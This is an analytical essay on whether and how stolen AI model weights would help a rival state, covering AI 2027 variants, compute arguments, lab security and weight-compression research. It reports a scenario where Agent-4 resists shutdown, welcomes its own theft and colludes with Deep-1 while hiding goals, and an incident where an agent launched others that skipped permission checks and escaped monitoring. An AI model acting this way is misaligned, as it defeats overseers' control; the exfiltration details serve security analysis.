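The AI Futures Project published a variant in January 2026 in which the theft helps China much more. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) keeps the 2027 timeline. The two main changes are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

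China begins more than six months behind and steals Agent-2 early in 2027. DeepCent trains it further and turns it into its flagship model, Deep-1. By October, Deep-1 does most of DeepCent's research, writes its training code, chooses its experiments and handles its security.

In October, China steals the weights of Agent-4 as well. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down and wants the theft to succeed. DeepCent tells Deep-1 to learn what it can from Agent-4, which supplies what Veld calls "a wealth of algorithmic insights". Copies of Deep-1 become far more capable, and by the end of the month DeepCent's own tests show it to be nearly as good as Agent-4. DeepCent renames it Deep-2. For fear of sabotage, DeepCent then stops running Agent-4 and stores its weights, but Deep-2 keeps what it has learned.

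In *AI 2027*, a spy has to carry the design of Agent-3 to Beijing, whereas in Veld's scenario the stolen model can explain better methods itself. This is more plausible for Agent-4 than for Agent-2, because Agent-4 was doing OpenBrain's research and is better at it than any human. But Veld assumes that much of this knowledge is in the weights. China steals a full copy of the weights. OpenBrain's copies of Agent-4 also share a memory bank, which OpenBrain locks that same month, and any findings stored only there would have stayed behind. The stolen copy might work some of them out again, but that would take time and compute.

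Agent-4 also has to be willing to help. It cooperates with Deep-1 because both models have their own goals that they hide from the people around them. A stolen model that stayed loyal to OpenBrain might refuse to help or give bad advice, which is why DeepCent's leaders worry about American trickery. China benefits from Agent-4's knowledge, but the resulting research system no longer works for China.

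By early November, the United States is behind China for the first time, only partly because of the theft. In late October, after tests of Agent-4 produce ambiguous results, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The United States gives up its most capable model just after China has absorbed the model's knowledge. The government then has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris, which has merged with NeuroMorph. It also puts more than 300,000 automated researchers to work on Elaris's model. By December, the United States has narrowly retaken the lead.

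Veld's China therefore stays ahead for about a month. Even Agent-4 and Deep-2 predict that the Americans will overtake China, because the United States has far more compute. The same applies to the more than a dozen other countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, that start using Agent-4 when its weights become public in November. Russia now has a model that is better at AI research than any human, a much bigger gain than the secrets its spies stole in *AI 2027*, but its government still expects the United States to leave it behind.

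*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, comments at the end of Veld's scenario that it feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Before reading it, Kokotajlo had not thought carefully about what would happen if China stole Agent-4 and gave it to Deep-1 to study. Kokotajlo thinks the United States might simply have kept racing and won. Veld's scenario is a reason to take a second theft more seriously, since a model like Agent-4 could give the thief more than Agent-2 did, but it doesn't show that such a theft is likely.

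### What the authors have changed since

The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates several times and its estimates of speed at least once, but has not published a new version of the theft. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

Most of the revisions concern when the team expects an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a recommendation rather than a forecast, described how the American and Chinese governments could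 delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention, compared with the end of 2027 in *AI 2027*.

The revision most relevant to the theft came in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They did not give the theft a new date. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 22 months between its publication and the theft would become about 29, moving the theft from February to about September 2027.

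They also lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. The progress multiplier has to be lower than that, because it also counts the time experiments take. *AI 2027* has the multiplier reaching 2 by the end of the year, so a model stolen now would be worth less to the thief than the scenario implies for the same date.

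Lifland and colleagues' new forecasting model also predicts a somewhat slower rise from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Unlike the old one, it accounts for the time needed to train a new AI model before a better algorithm can have its full effect. This delay could help a thief, because the developer would take longer to replace the stolen model, but it could also hurt a thief with few chips, who would need longer for each training run. They don't work out which effect would be larger.

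The same update checks the conditions that *AI 2027* set for the theft by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues still thought a gap of about six months between American and Chinese models was basically right. One composite score of AI ability put the gap at four months, but they suspected this was too short, since it implied China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also still considered 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's AI compute. They thought American security was worse than they had forecast, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own AI agents, though the weights alone might be better protected.

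AI 2027 was wrong about the Chinese government, which, as far as its writers could tell, had not merged the country's AI companies or made a priority of getting them more compute. This affects how useful a theft would be as well as how likely it is. In the scenario, DeepCent gets so much out of Agent-2 partly because it has nearly all of China's AI compute and the country's best researchers. If a single Chinese company received the stolen weights today, it would have only its own chips and staff, unless the government shared the model among several companies.

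The AI Futures Project listed twelve posts between December 2025 and early October 2026. One forecasts China's progress with the machines that print circuits onto chips, and that progress will affect how many copies of a stolen model China could run. Judging by their titles, none of the posts is a new forecast of theft or security, so Dean's figures from April 2025 are still the team's most detailed account of what China would gain from stealing a model.

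## The view that computing power decides more than the theft does

Some forecasters expect China to steal the most important American models but think the theft will decide little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued this after the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 led many people to expect a smaller American lead. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he wrote that he already expected a small lead, because American companies would have poor security and China would probably steal their models and secrets. He would also expect the United States to steal DeepSeek's models if DeepSeek were ahead and kept them private.

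The forecast covers only scenarios in which very powerful AI arrives soon, before companies have had time to secure themselves. Greenblatt divides these scenarios by what the AI can do.

| What the AI can do | Security Greenblatt expects | Whether a rival gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the labour in AI research tenfold | Weak, perhaps SL3 at most | Easily, if it wants to |
| Outperform top human experts | Somewhat better, perhaps SL4 at most | Probably |
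| Far exceed any human | Better again, partly because AIs work on it | Probably not |

The last row is the least certain. Greenblatt thinks rivals might by then make an unprecedented effort to steal the model, and says only that he "currently" expects the defences to hold.

In the main story of *AI 2027*, China never gets a model better than Agent-2, which still needs people to direct its research. Greenblatt's thief also gets models that can fully replace human experts, so it gains more from the theft than DeepCent does. If both sides have the same models, the remaining differences he names are compute, how long each side takes to adapt a stolen model to its own systems, and how well it then uses the model. He thinks compute matters most, partly because the AIs can help with the other two. A stolen model can rewrite the software it runs on, as Agent-2 does for DeepCent, but it can't quickly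 produce more chips.

DeepSeek's success changed Greenblatt's forecast in one respect, because a country with good AI engineers should need less time to adapt what it steals. He also thought that a more competitive China would make it harder to win political support for expensive security, but he still wanted high security in place before superintelligence.

Countries with equal models can still differ in more than compute. A commenter on the post asked who would win a fight between two countries with the same superintelligent system if one had ten times the compute and the other had five times as many drones.

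### Equal models and unequal numbers of chips

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim, who led the team that studied compute at RAND, predicted that China would probably match the best American models that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. The prediction was too early, since most estimates a year later still had Chinese models several months behind, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

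Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with only a few lines can make a flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products. In the same way, American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with far less compute can train one equally good model. But it can't run as many copies or support as many companies at the frontier. Heim was writing about models that China trains itself. The argument also applies to theft, because the thief gets a model as good as the original but no more chips.

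He asks readers to think of AI systems as remote employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ ten times as many, including in AI research. The ratio may be a little high. RAND's republished version of the article, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), has a chart that gives the United States 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4.

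Ten times as many AI researchers would not make research ten times as fast, because they would have to share the chips on which they test their ideas. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the *AI 2027* forecast, estimates that if a company had a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, but no more compute, it would progress only 25 times as fast. If every tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, that factor is the cube root of 25, or about 2.9. A country with ten times the compute can also run ten times as many experiments, so its advantage should be larger than 2.9.

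This estimate also helps to explain why a theft might matter less than it seems to. The stolen model gives the thief a huge supply of skilled researchers, but once both sides have that, progress is limited by experiments rather than by a shortage of researchers. The thief has to run its experiments on its own chips.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024, Heim called stealing weights a shortcut that could reduce or even remove a thief's need for chips, and said that such leaks completely undermine export controls. He later said that a country with ten times the compute in effect has ten times as many AI agents. The two remarks are consistent if the first refers to the tens of thousands of chips used to train a model, which the thief doesn't need, and not to the chips it still needs to run the stolen model.

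Greenblatt therefore concludes that export controls also need to cover chips used for inference, which means running a finished model. Controls that only prevent large training runs do little against a thief who skips the training. Until shortly before Heim wrote his article, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip suited to inference. The United States had already restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Heim told ChinaTalk matters more for running models than for training them.

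Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, took Heim's argument further in the summer of 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, he said that countries can steal weights and copy each other's methods, so what counts in the long term is how much AI each can use. He described this as a way to judge the competition over ten years. Over that period, it hardly matters who had the better model for a few months. But Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* forecast that those few months will come during an intelligence explosion, when they could matter a great deal.

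### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two ways the competition between the US and China could go by the year the company expects AI to transform the economy. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. An American company releases a much better model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by using them faster in its economy and armed forces.

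American policy determines which scenario happens. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and prevents Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also curbs distillation, which Anthropic considers one of the main reasons Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In the second, it takes none of these steps, or even loosens its chip controls. Chinese developers also keep using American models for their own AI research, which gives them part of what they would gain by stealing a research model.

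Anthropic doesn't think clever methods can make up for a shortage of chips, because developers need chips to find those methods. It writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", since more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and then to models that can help build their successors.

Neither scenario includes the theft of weights. If China stole a leading research model, it would gain 12 to 24 months in the first scenario but only a few months in the second. So the chip controls that Anthropic wants would make a theft more valuable to China, but leave it with fewer chips to run the stolen model. By Anthropic's reasoning, the United States should then pull ahead again, but the paper doesn't estimate how long that would take.

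Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it sells frontier models that compete with Chinese ones. In 2025 it urged the US government to limit China's access to advanced chips and crack down on smuggling. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the company released its 2026 paper while President Trump was visiting China. Anthropic may also prefer to discuss its rivals' chips and copying rather than the chance that a spy could take its own weights. None of this makes the argument about compute wrong, and Heim and Greenblatt, who don't sell models, reached similar conclusions. But Anthropic says only that the lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the government does what it asks.

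### Whether a stolen model is only a snapshot

A more sceptical argument is that a stolen model loses its value within months as the developer builds better ones. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez put this to Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights. Nevo agreed that it was relevant to which country will have the most capable models, but said a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about misuse, where age matters less because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer has a better one.

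Rodriguez and Nevo were comparing the stolen model with different things. It soon falls behind the developer's newest model, but it may stay ahead of what the thief could have built alone for much longer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces Agent-2 about a month after the theft, but Agent-2 is still far better than DeepCent's own models.

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, Banerjee comes closer to making the sceptical argument himself. He doubts that a stolen model would sell for much if anyone can download an open-weight model only a couple of months behind. But he makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. He thinks that if OpenAI had an in-house model with a research multiplier of 5, stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a country that is behind to leapfrog the leader. Like *AI 2027*, Banerjee assumes that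 the thief would get the same multiplier as the developer. So neither he nor Nevo thinks that an internal research model would lose most of its value within months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a better reason to expect the benefit of theft to fade. Even if a company with little compute learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a model, it would still have to train its own version. That might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Stealing the weights avoids this delay the first time. But once the developer has a newer model, the thief has to steal again or train its own, which takes longer with fewer chips.

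Epoch AI also expects companies with more compute to run more copies of the best models on their own research. This could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet large. It judged that copying, distillation and clever engineering together probably couldn't make up for a developer having a tenth of the compute, though it called its evidence limited and didn't rule out that they could.

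In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill raises an objection to the idea that a company whose models train their successors must stay ahead. Suppose GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 without training the earlier models. Whitfill asks whether OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping its competitors, and it couldn't stop one that had stolen the weights. The competitor would avoid using a lot of compute, since AI companies use most of theirs on experiments. But OpenAI has GPT-8 too, and the compute it has already used doesn't slow it down now. The competitor gets to GPT-9 first only if it has enough chips, or if OpenAI uses its own for something else, such as serving customers.

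### Where this view parts from Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Greenblatt, Heim and Banerjee agree with Aschenbrenner that a thief would gain a great deal from a model that can do an expert's work, but they disagree with him about what the victim would have left. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner mentions the trillions of dollars America will invest in AI and writes that "none of that matters" if China can steal the weights. But much of that money will buy chips and data centres, which the United States would still have after the theft. If both countries run the same automated researcher, the one with more chips should get more research out of it.

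Aschenbrenner could accept most of this, because he also calls compute probably the most important bottleneck. But he thinks China may end up building more of it than the United States. If it does, the view that compute matters more than the theft implies that China would win after a theft. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls remain poorly enforced, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them well. China would therefore be short of chips for years after a theft in 2027, but might not be after one in 2033.

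The speed of AI progress at the time also matters. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. Aschenbrenner's figures give the same range at the ordinary pace of progress. But at the pace he expects from fully automated research, a tenfold gain would take about 2.4 months. A thief with few chips would need longer than that, but the lead could still be too short for the safety work Aschenbrenner wants.

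The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, agrees that "it all comes down to compute", and gives this as the reason China never closes the gap even after stealing both secrets and weights. But it counts the compute of the largest project in each country, while Heim counts the country's total. It estimates that the United States had about five times as much compute as China in 2024. The American compute was spread over many companies, with about 15% of the world total at Google and 5% to 10% at OpenAI. In the forecast, China puts 10% of the world's compute into a single project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, so the few months that China gains from the theft matter much more than they would if the lead were fivefold.

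But China had not created such a project by August 2026, and *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1%. If DeepSeek alone received a stolen OpenAI model, it would have between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute on those early figures, which is close to the gap Heim had in mind.

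## Whether the weights would be stolen, and how often

All these forecasts assume that a state can get the weights if it wants them badly enough. Part of the published support for *AI 2027* comes from two small polls that Dean cites. At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 people who answered agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. In January 2025, about ten people on a Zoom call gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole such weights in 2027.

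If the 27 had been a random sample of security specialists, the 95% confidence interval around their 78% would run from about 59% to 89%, which is still a majority. But they had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, and people who worry about theft have more reason to attend one. Respondents could also tick "agree" whether they thought the chance was 55% or 95%. The question covered theft by any state of any frontier model over five years, while *AI 2027* has China steal one particular model in early 2027. Even someone who put the five-year chance at 78%, and thought every year equally risky, would give only about 26% for a single year.

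The January poll is even weaker evidence. It had only ten respondents, so one person switching from 0% to 100% would move the average by ten points. Dean's scenario also departs from the poll, always toward a stronger American response. The respondents gave a 42% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would reach SL5 before 2028, while Dean has OpenBrain reach it at the end of 2027. In the scenario, the US government also discovers the theft within four weeks, because it is watching AI companies more closely by then. Detection affects how many thefts to expect, because a thief whose first operation goes unnoticed may be able to repeat it.

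### The forecast for December 2026

Dean forecast that by now the leading American developer would protect its weights at SL3, enough to stop criminal gangs and industrial spies but not a foreign intelligence agency. The weights would take up about 8 terabytes. Dean counts 2,000 employees with privileged access, who know the company's recent secrets but can't necessarily copy its weights.

The security level looks about right. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about internal models, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic described the safeguards for its ASL-3 standard, which aims to protect weights against attackers other than states. Its August 2026 risk report still does not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written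 from a security specialist's point of view. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic's account of its own defences is better evidence than either poll, because the company knows them well and has little reason to understate them. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it knows less about their defences and its own position looks more acceptable if nobody else does better.

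Anthropic may not fully meet its own ASL-3 security standard, which is supposed to keep out corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic depends on large cloud companies for its computing power, and a company that runs the data center has far better access than an ordinary intruder.

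Anthropic was ahead of the scenario in limiting outgoing data, though. In May 2025 it was already doing this and requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions, whereas OpenBrain shuts its high-bandwidth connections only after China has taken Agent-2. The August risk report lists ten controls on the weights but blacks out caveats on six, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits are.

They also can't tell how quickly the company would notice a theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. An agent that quietly copied files would have drawn less attention, although the limits on outgoing data might still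 have stopped it.

Developers don't publish the size of their frontier models, so outsiders can't check the 8-terabyte figure. It may be too high, because most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of the training compute that *AI 2027* had assumed for OpenBrain. By a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a tenfold cut in compute would shrink the file from 8 terabytes to about 2.5. A smaller file would make theft easier than Dean assumed, though unreleased research models could be larger than the released ones.

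Attackers' tools have improved faster than forecast. Dean expected the best internal model to solve 80% of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, at the end of 2025 and all of it in December 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved every task by April 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, but a thief could get in through any important one they fail to fix.

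Companies probably can't close the remaining gap alone. In the November workshop poll, 17 of 27 people agreed that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and either a legal requirement or a strong legal incentive. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible measures. They put a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage first in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running ranked fourth. Dean had guessed that leading companies were already relying on such hardware in 2024, but the ranking suggests that much of this work remains.

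The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly for developers approaching fully automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward that stage with defences about two levels below SL5. Dean expects the step from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority. Most of the workshop participants doubted that anyone could do it in under six months with a budget of more than $100 billion.

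### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the following year. The known incidents involve other kinds of loss, which can easily be confused with weight theft in news coverage.

The most prominent incident was the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 large technology firms because of the model's hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced this limited release. The group came in through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its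 advanced Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what seems to be the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to obtain a key to several models, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Nobody took any weights, so the intruders could use the model only on Anthropic's computers and lost it when Anthropic revoked their access. A thief with the weights could have kept using it indefinitely.

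Other incidents involved know-how. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker apparently reached no training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the case in arguing for more government help. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic has also accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its models since February 2026.

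The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that those labs don't have the weights. A company that could run Claude on its own chips wouldn't need to collect Claude's answers through Anthropic's service. But an intelligence agency could hold a stolen copy without sharing it with commercial labs.

The absence of publicly reported thefts is only modestly reassuring. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach that April, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. A state that stole a model for research would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not notice it. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal framework that would class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If the law required companies to report all such incidents, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no thefts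 had occurred, or at least none that the companies had noticed.

The record also comes mostly from years when a stolen model was worth less. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe, so spies who held back in 2024 may try to steal a model that can do AI research. They have the skills to try. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese hackers have breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. Anthropic expects the temptation to steal weights to grow as it blocks easier routes, including distillation. On this evidence, a determined state could probably steal a research model today, but there is much less evidence about whether or when China will decide to.

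### Whether China could steal Agent-3 too

In the main story of *AI 2027*, China steals only one model. According to a footnote, Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, so OpenBrain can slow a thief by closing high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Another theft like the first would then take more than three months. An all-out Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would at least know about it in advance.

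One reviewer who had commented on the scenario before its release disagreed in a later online discussion, guessing that China would also have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 because limits on outgoing data now seemed less effective. Developers were moving toward smaller models, which take less time to copy, with more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. A thief might also compress the file, or extract only what reinforcement learning had added and build that into its own model. The reviewer still considered a single theft plausible, but less likely. OpenBrain makes only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three.

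One of the scenario's writers conceded much of this. The team had considered a second theft a toss-up when writing the story, and left it out for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it had too little to gain to justify the extra effort.

The argument that China would gain little from theft is weak by itself, because at the scenario's speeds a two-month lag in August 2027 equals nearly three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The argument is much stronger if the theft is also slow. A model that takes three months to copy is three months old when it arrives, and DeepCent, at two months behind, already has something better. OpenBrain therefore only has to make copying take longer than China's lag, rather than make theft impossible, but a thief who can shrink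 the file can copy it faster than that.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models have to work straight away. A thief can compress a model much more and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much compression this allows on two small open-weight models from Alibaba.

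The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each of which normally takes 16 bits to store. Brown and colleagues cut this to 1.15 bits, then retrained the model on about 0.01% as much text as in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

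The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. At about 1.5 bits its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, losing roughly half of its advantage over guessing. At 3 bits it still scored 65.5%. Brown and colleagues gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that bigger models are harder to compress. They suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. But for that model they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not how well it worked afterwards.

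Nobody knows how well retraining on ordinary text would restore a frontier research model's abilities. Exams test knowledge and short answers, but a thief in these forecasts wants a model that can do competent research for long stretches. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, so this retraining might not restore it.

Compression could still have a large effect on *AI 2027*. Dean's file sizes assume 8 bits per parameter, so compressing to 1.15 bits would shrink the file about sevenfold. A three-month copying job would then take about 13 days. At 3 bits it would take about 34 days, which is less than DeepCent's two-month lag.

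Less time also means less chance of getting caught. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* that the defender notices on any given day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

The table applies this to the three copying times.

| Chance of detection per day | 91 days (no compression) | 34 days (3 bits) | 13 days (1.15 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
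| 1% | 40% | 71% | 88% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 51% |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection, so low that compression hardly matters because even the uncompressed three-month theft nearly always succeeds. Compression matters most against a competent defender. With a 5% daily chance of detection, OpenBrain would almost certainly catch the three-month theft but would miss the compressed 13-day theft about half the time. The formula favors the thief because it ignores the chance that compressing the file on the victim's machines would attract attention.

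The study also assumes that the thief takes the model from a public-facing server, where the stolen data can hide among a vast number of ordinary replies. An internal research model has no outside customers, so OpenBrain could restrict the model's outgoing traffic much more tightly than a commercial product's, as long as the company's own researchers and agents didn't need the same connections. Keeping Agent-3 in-house gives the defence in *AI 2027* a better chance than the compression results alone suggest.

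Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves, including training a model to resist compression and rearranging its weights at intervals without changing what the model does. The training made the model only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The rearranging is meant to stop a thief from combining pieces taken at different times. A thief could undo it fairly easily for a single layer, but reconstructing the whole model looked much harder.

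They thought most highly of a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it takes a fraction of a second, and it survived further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark would help a company trace a model that turned up on the internet or in a competitor's product. It would help less against a state that ran the model in secret for its own research, because the company would need the stolen copy to check for the mark.

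## How much faster a stolen model would make the thief

A thief who copies an internal research model gets the model's abilities, but the developer's faster research also depended on its chips. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model seems to bring almost all of the speed-up with it. Two months after the theft, DeepCent is doing research at 4 times the normal speed with the stolen model, while OpenBrain, the developer, is at 5 times. Whether that is realistic depends on how much of the speed-up comes from the model and how much from computing power.

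### Running copies and running experiments

A developer uses its research chips to run copies of its model, which write code and suggest what to try, and to run experiments, many of which are small training runs. By March 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI.

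Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, explain why so much labour adds so little. They suppose that a model as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper, makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. The gain comes mostly from using the chips better:

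| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving the most urgent project nearly all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Redesigning experiments to be smaller | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs early and stopping failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies of one model sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The four gains multiply to about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. All four come from getting more research out of a given stock of chips. A thief could make the same changes but would have fewer chips.

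These factors are guesses, and a critical essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, points out how much the forecast depends on them. Without help from AI, the forecast's median times for reaching superintelligence add up to well over a century. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became 100 times faster, research would go about twice as fast. For faster coding alone to make research five times faster, coding would have to take about 80% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast doesn't require coding to take that large a share, because they expect researchers to plan their experiments differently once code takes almost no effort to produce.

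By June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a similar split, with 21% for experiments in the same quarter. In that forecast, the share for copies stays at 6% throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Dean keeps the share for copies low because OpenBrain already has plenty of research labour, and more copies would take chips away from experiments.

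The table shows what a thief with half as much compute as OpenBrain could do if the stolen model were as large as Agent-3 and ran as efficiently. OpenBrain's total compute is set to 100 and the thief's to 50.

| | Copies running | Compute for copies | Compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 250,000 | 6 | 25 |
| Thief with the same split | 125,000 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Thief with as many copies as OpenBrain | 250,000 | 6 | 9.5 |

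A thief with half the compute therefore has no shortage of researchers. It could match OpenBrain's number of copies by cutting its experiments by about a quarter. It can't match OpenBrain's experiments, because they would take half its chips, and it also needs chips for training and generating data.

The thief may get fewer copies than this. Dean assumes that OpenBrain runs its models on custom chips, which have about twice as much memory bandwidth for their processing power as an Nvidia H100. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it limits how fast a large model runs. On ordinary chips, the thief could use the same 6% share to run about 62,500 copies at OpenBrain's speed, instead of 125,000. The thief could also choose between running more copies and running them faster. Dean estimates that a thousand of OpenBrain's custom chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens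 (word fragments) a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

### A formula for the thief's pace

Some models of AI progress keep the two uses of compute apart. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two of them, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, in which the compute for experiments and the compute for automated labour are separate inputs. A simpler formula puts all research compute together and is enough for a first estimate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic analysis of agreements to pause AI, uses

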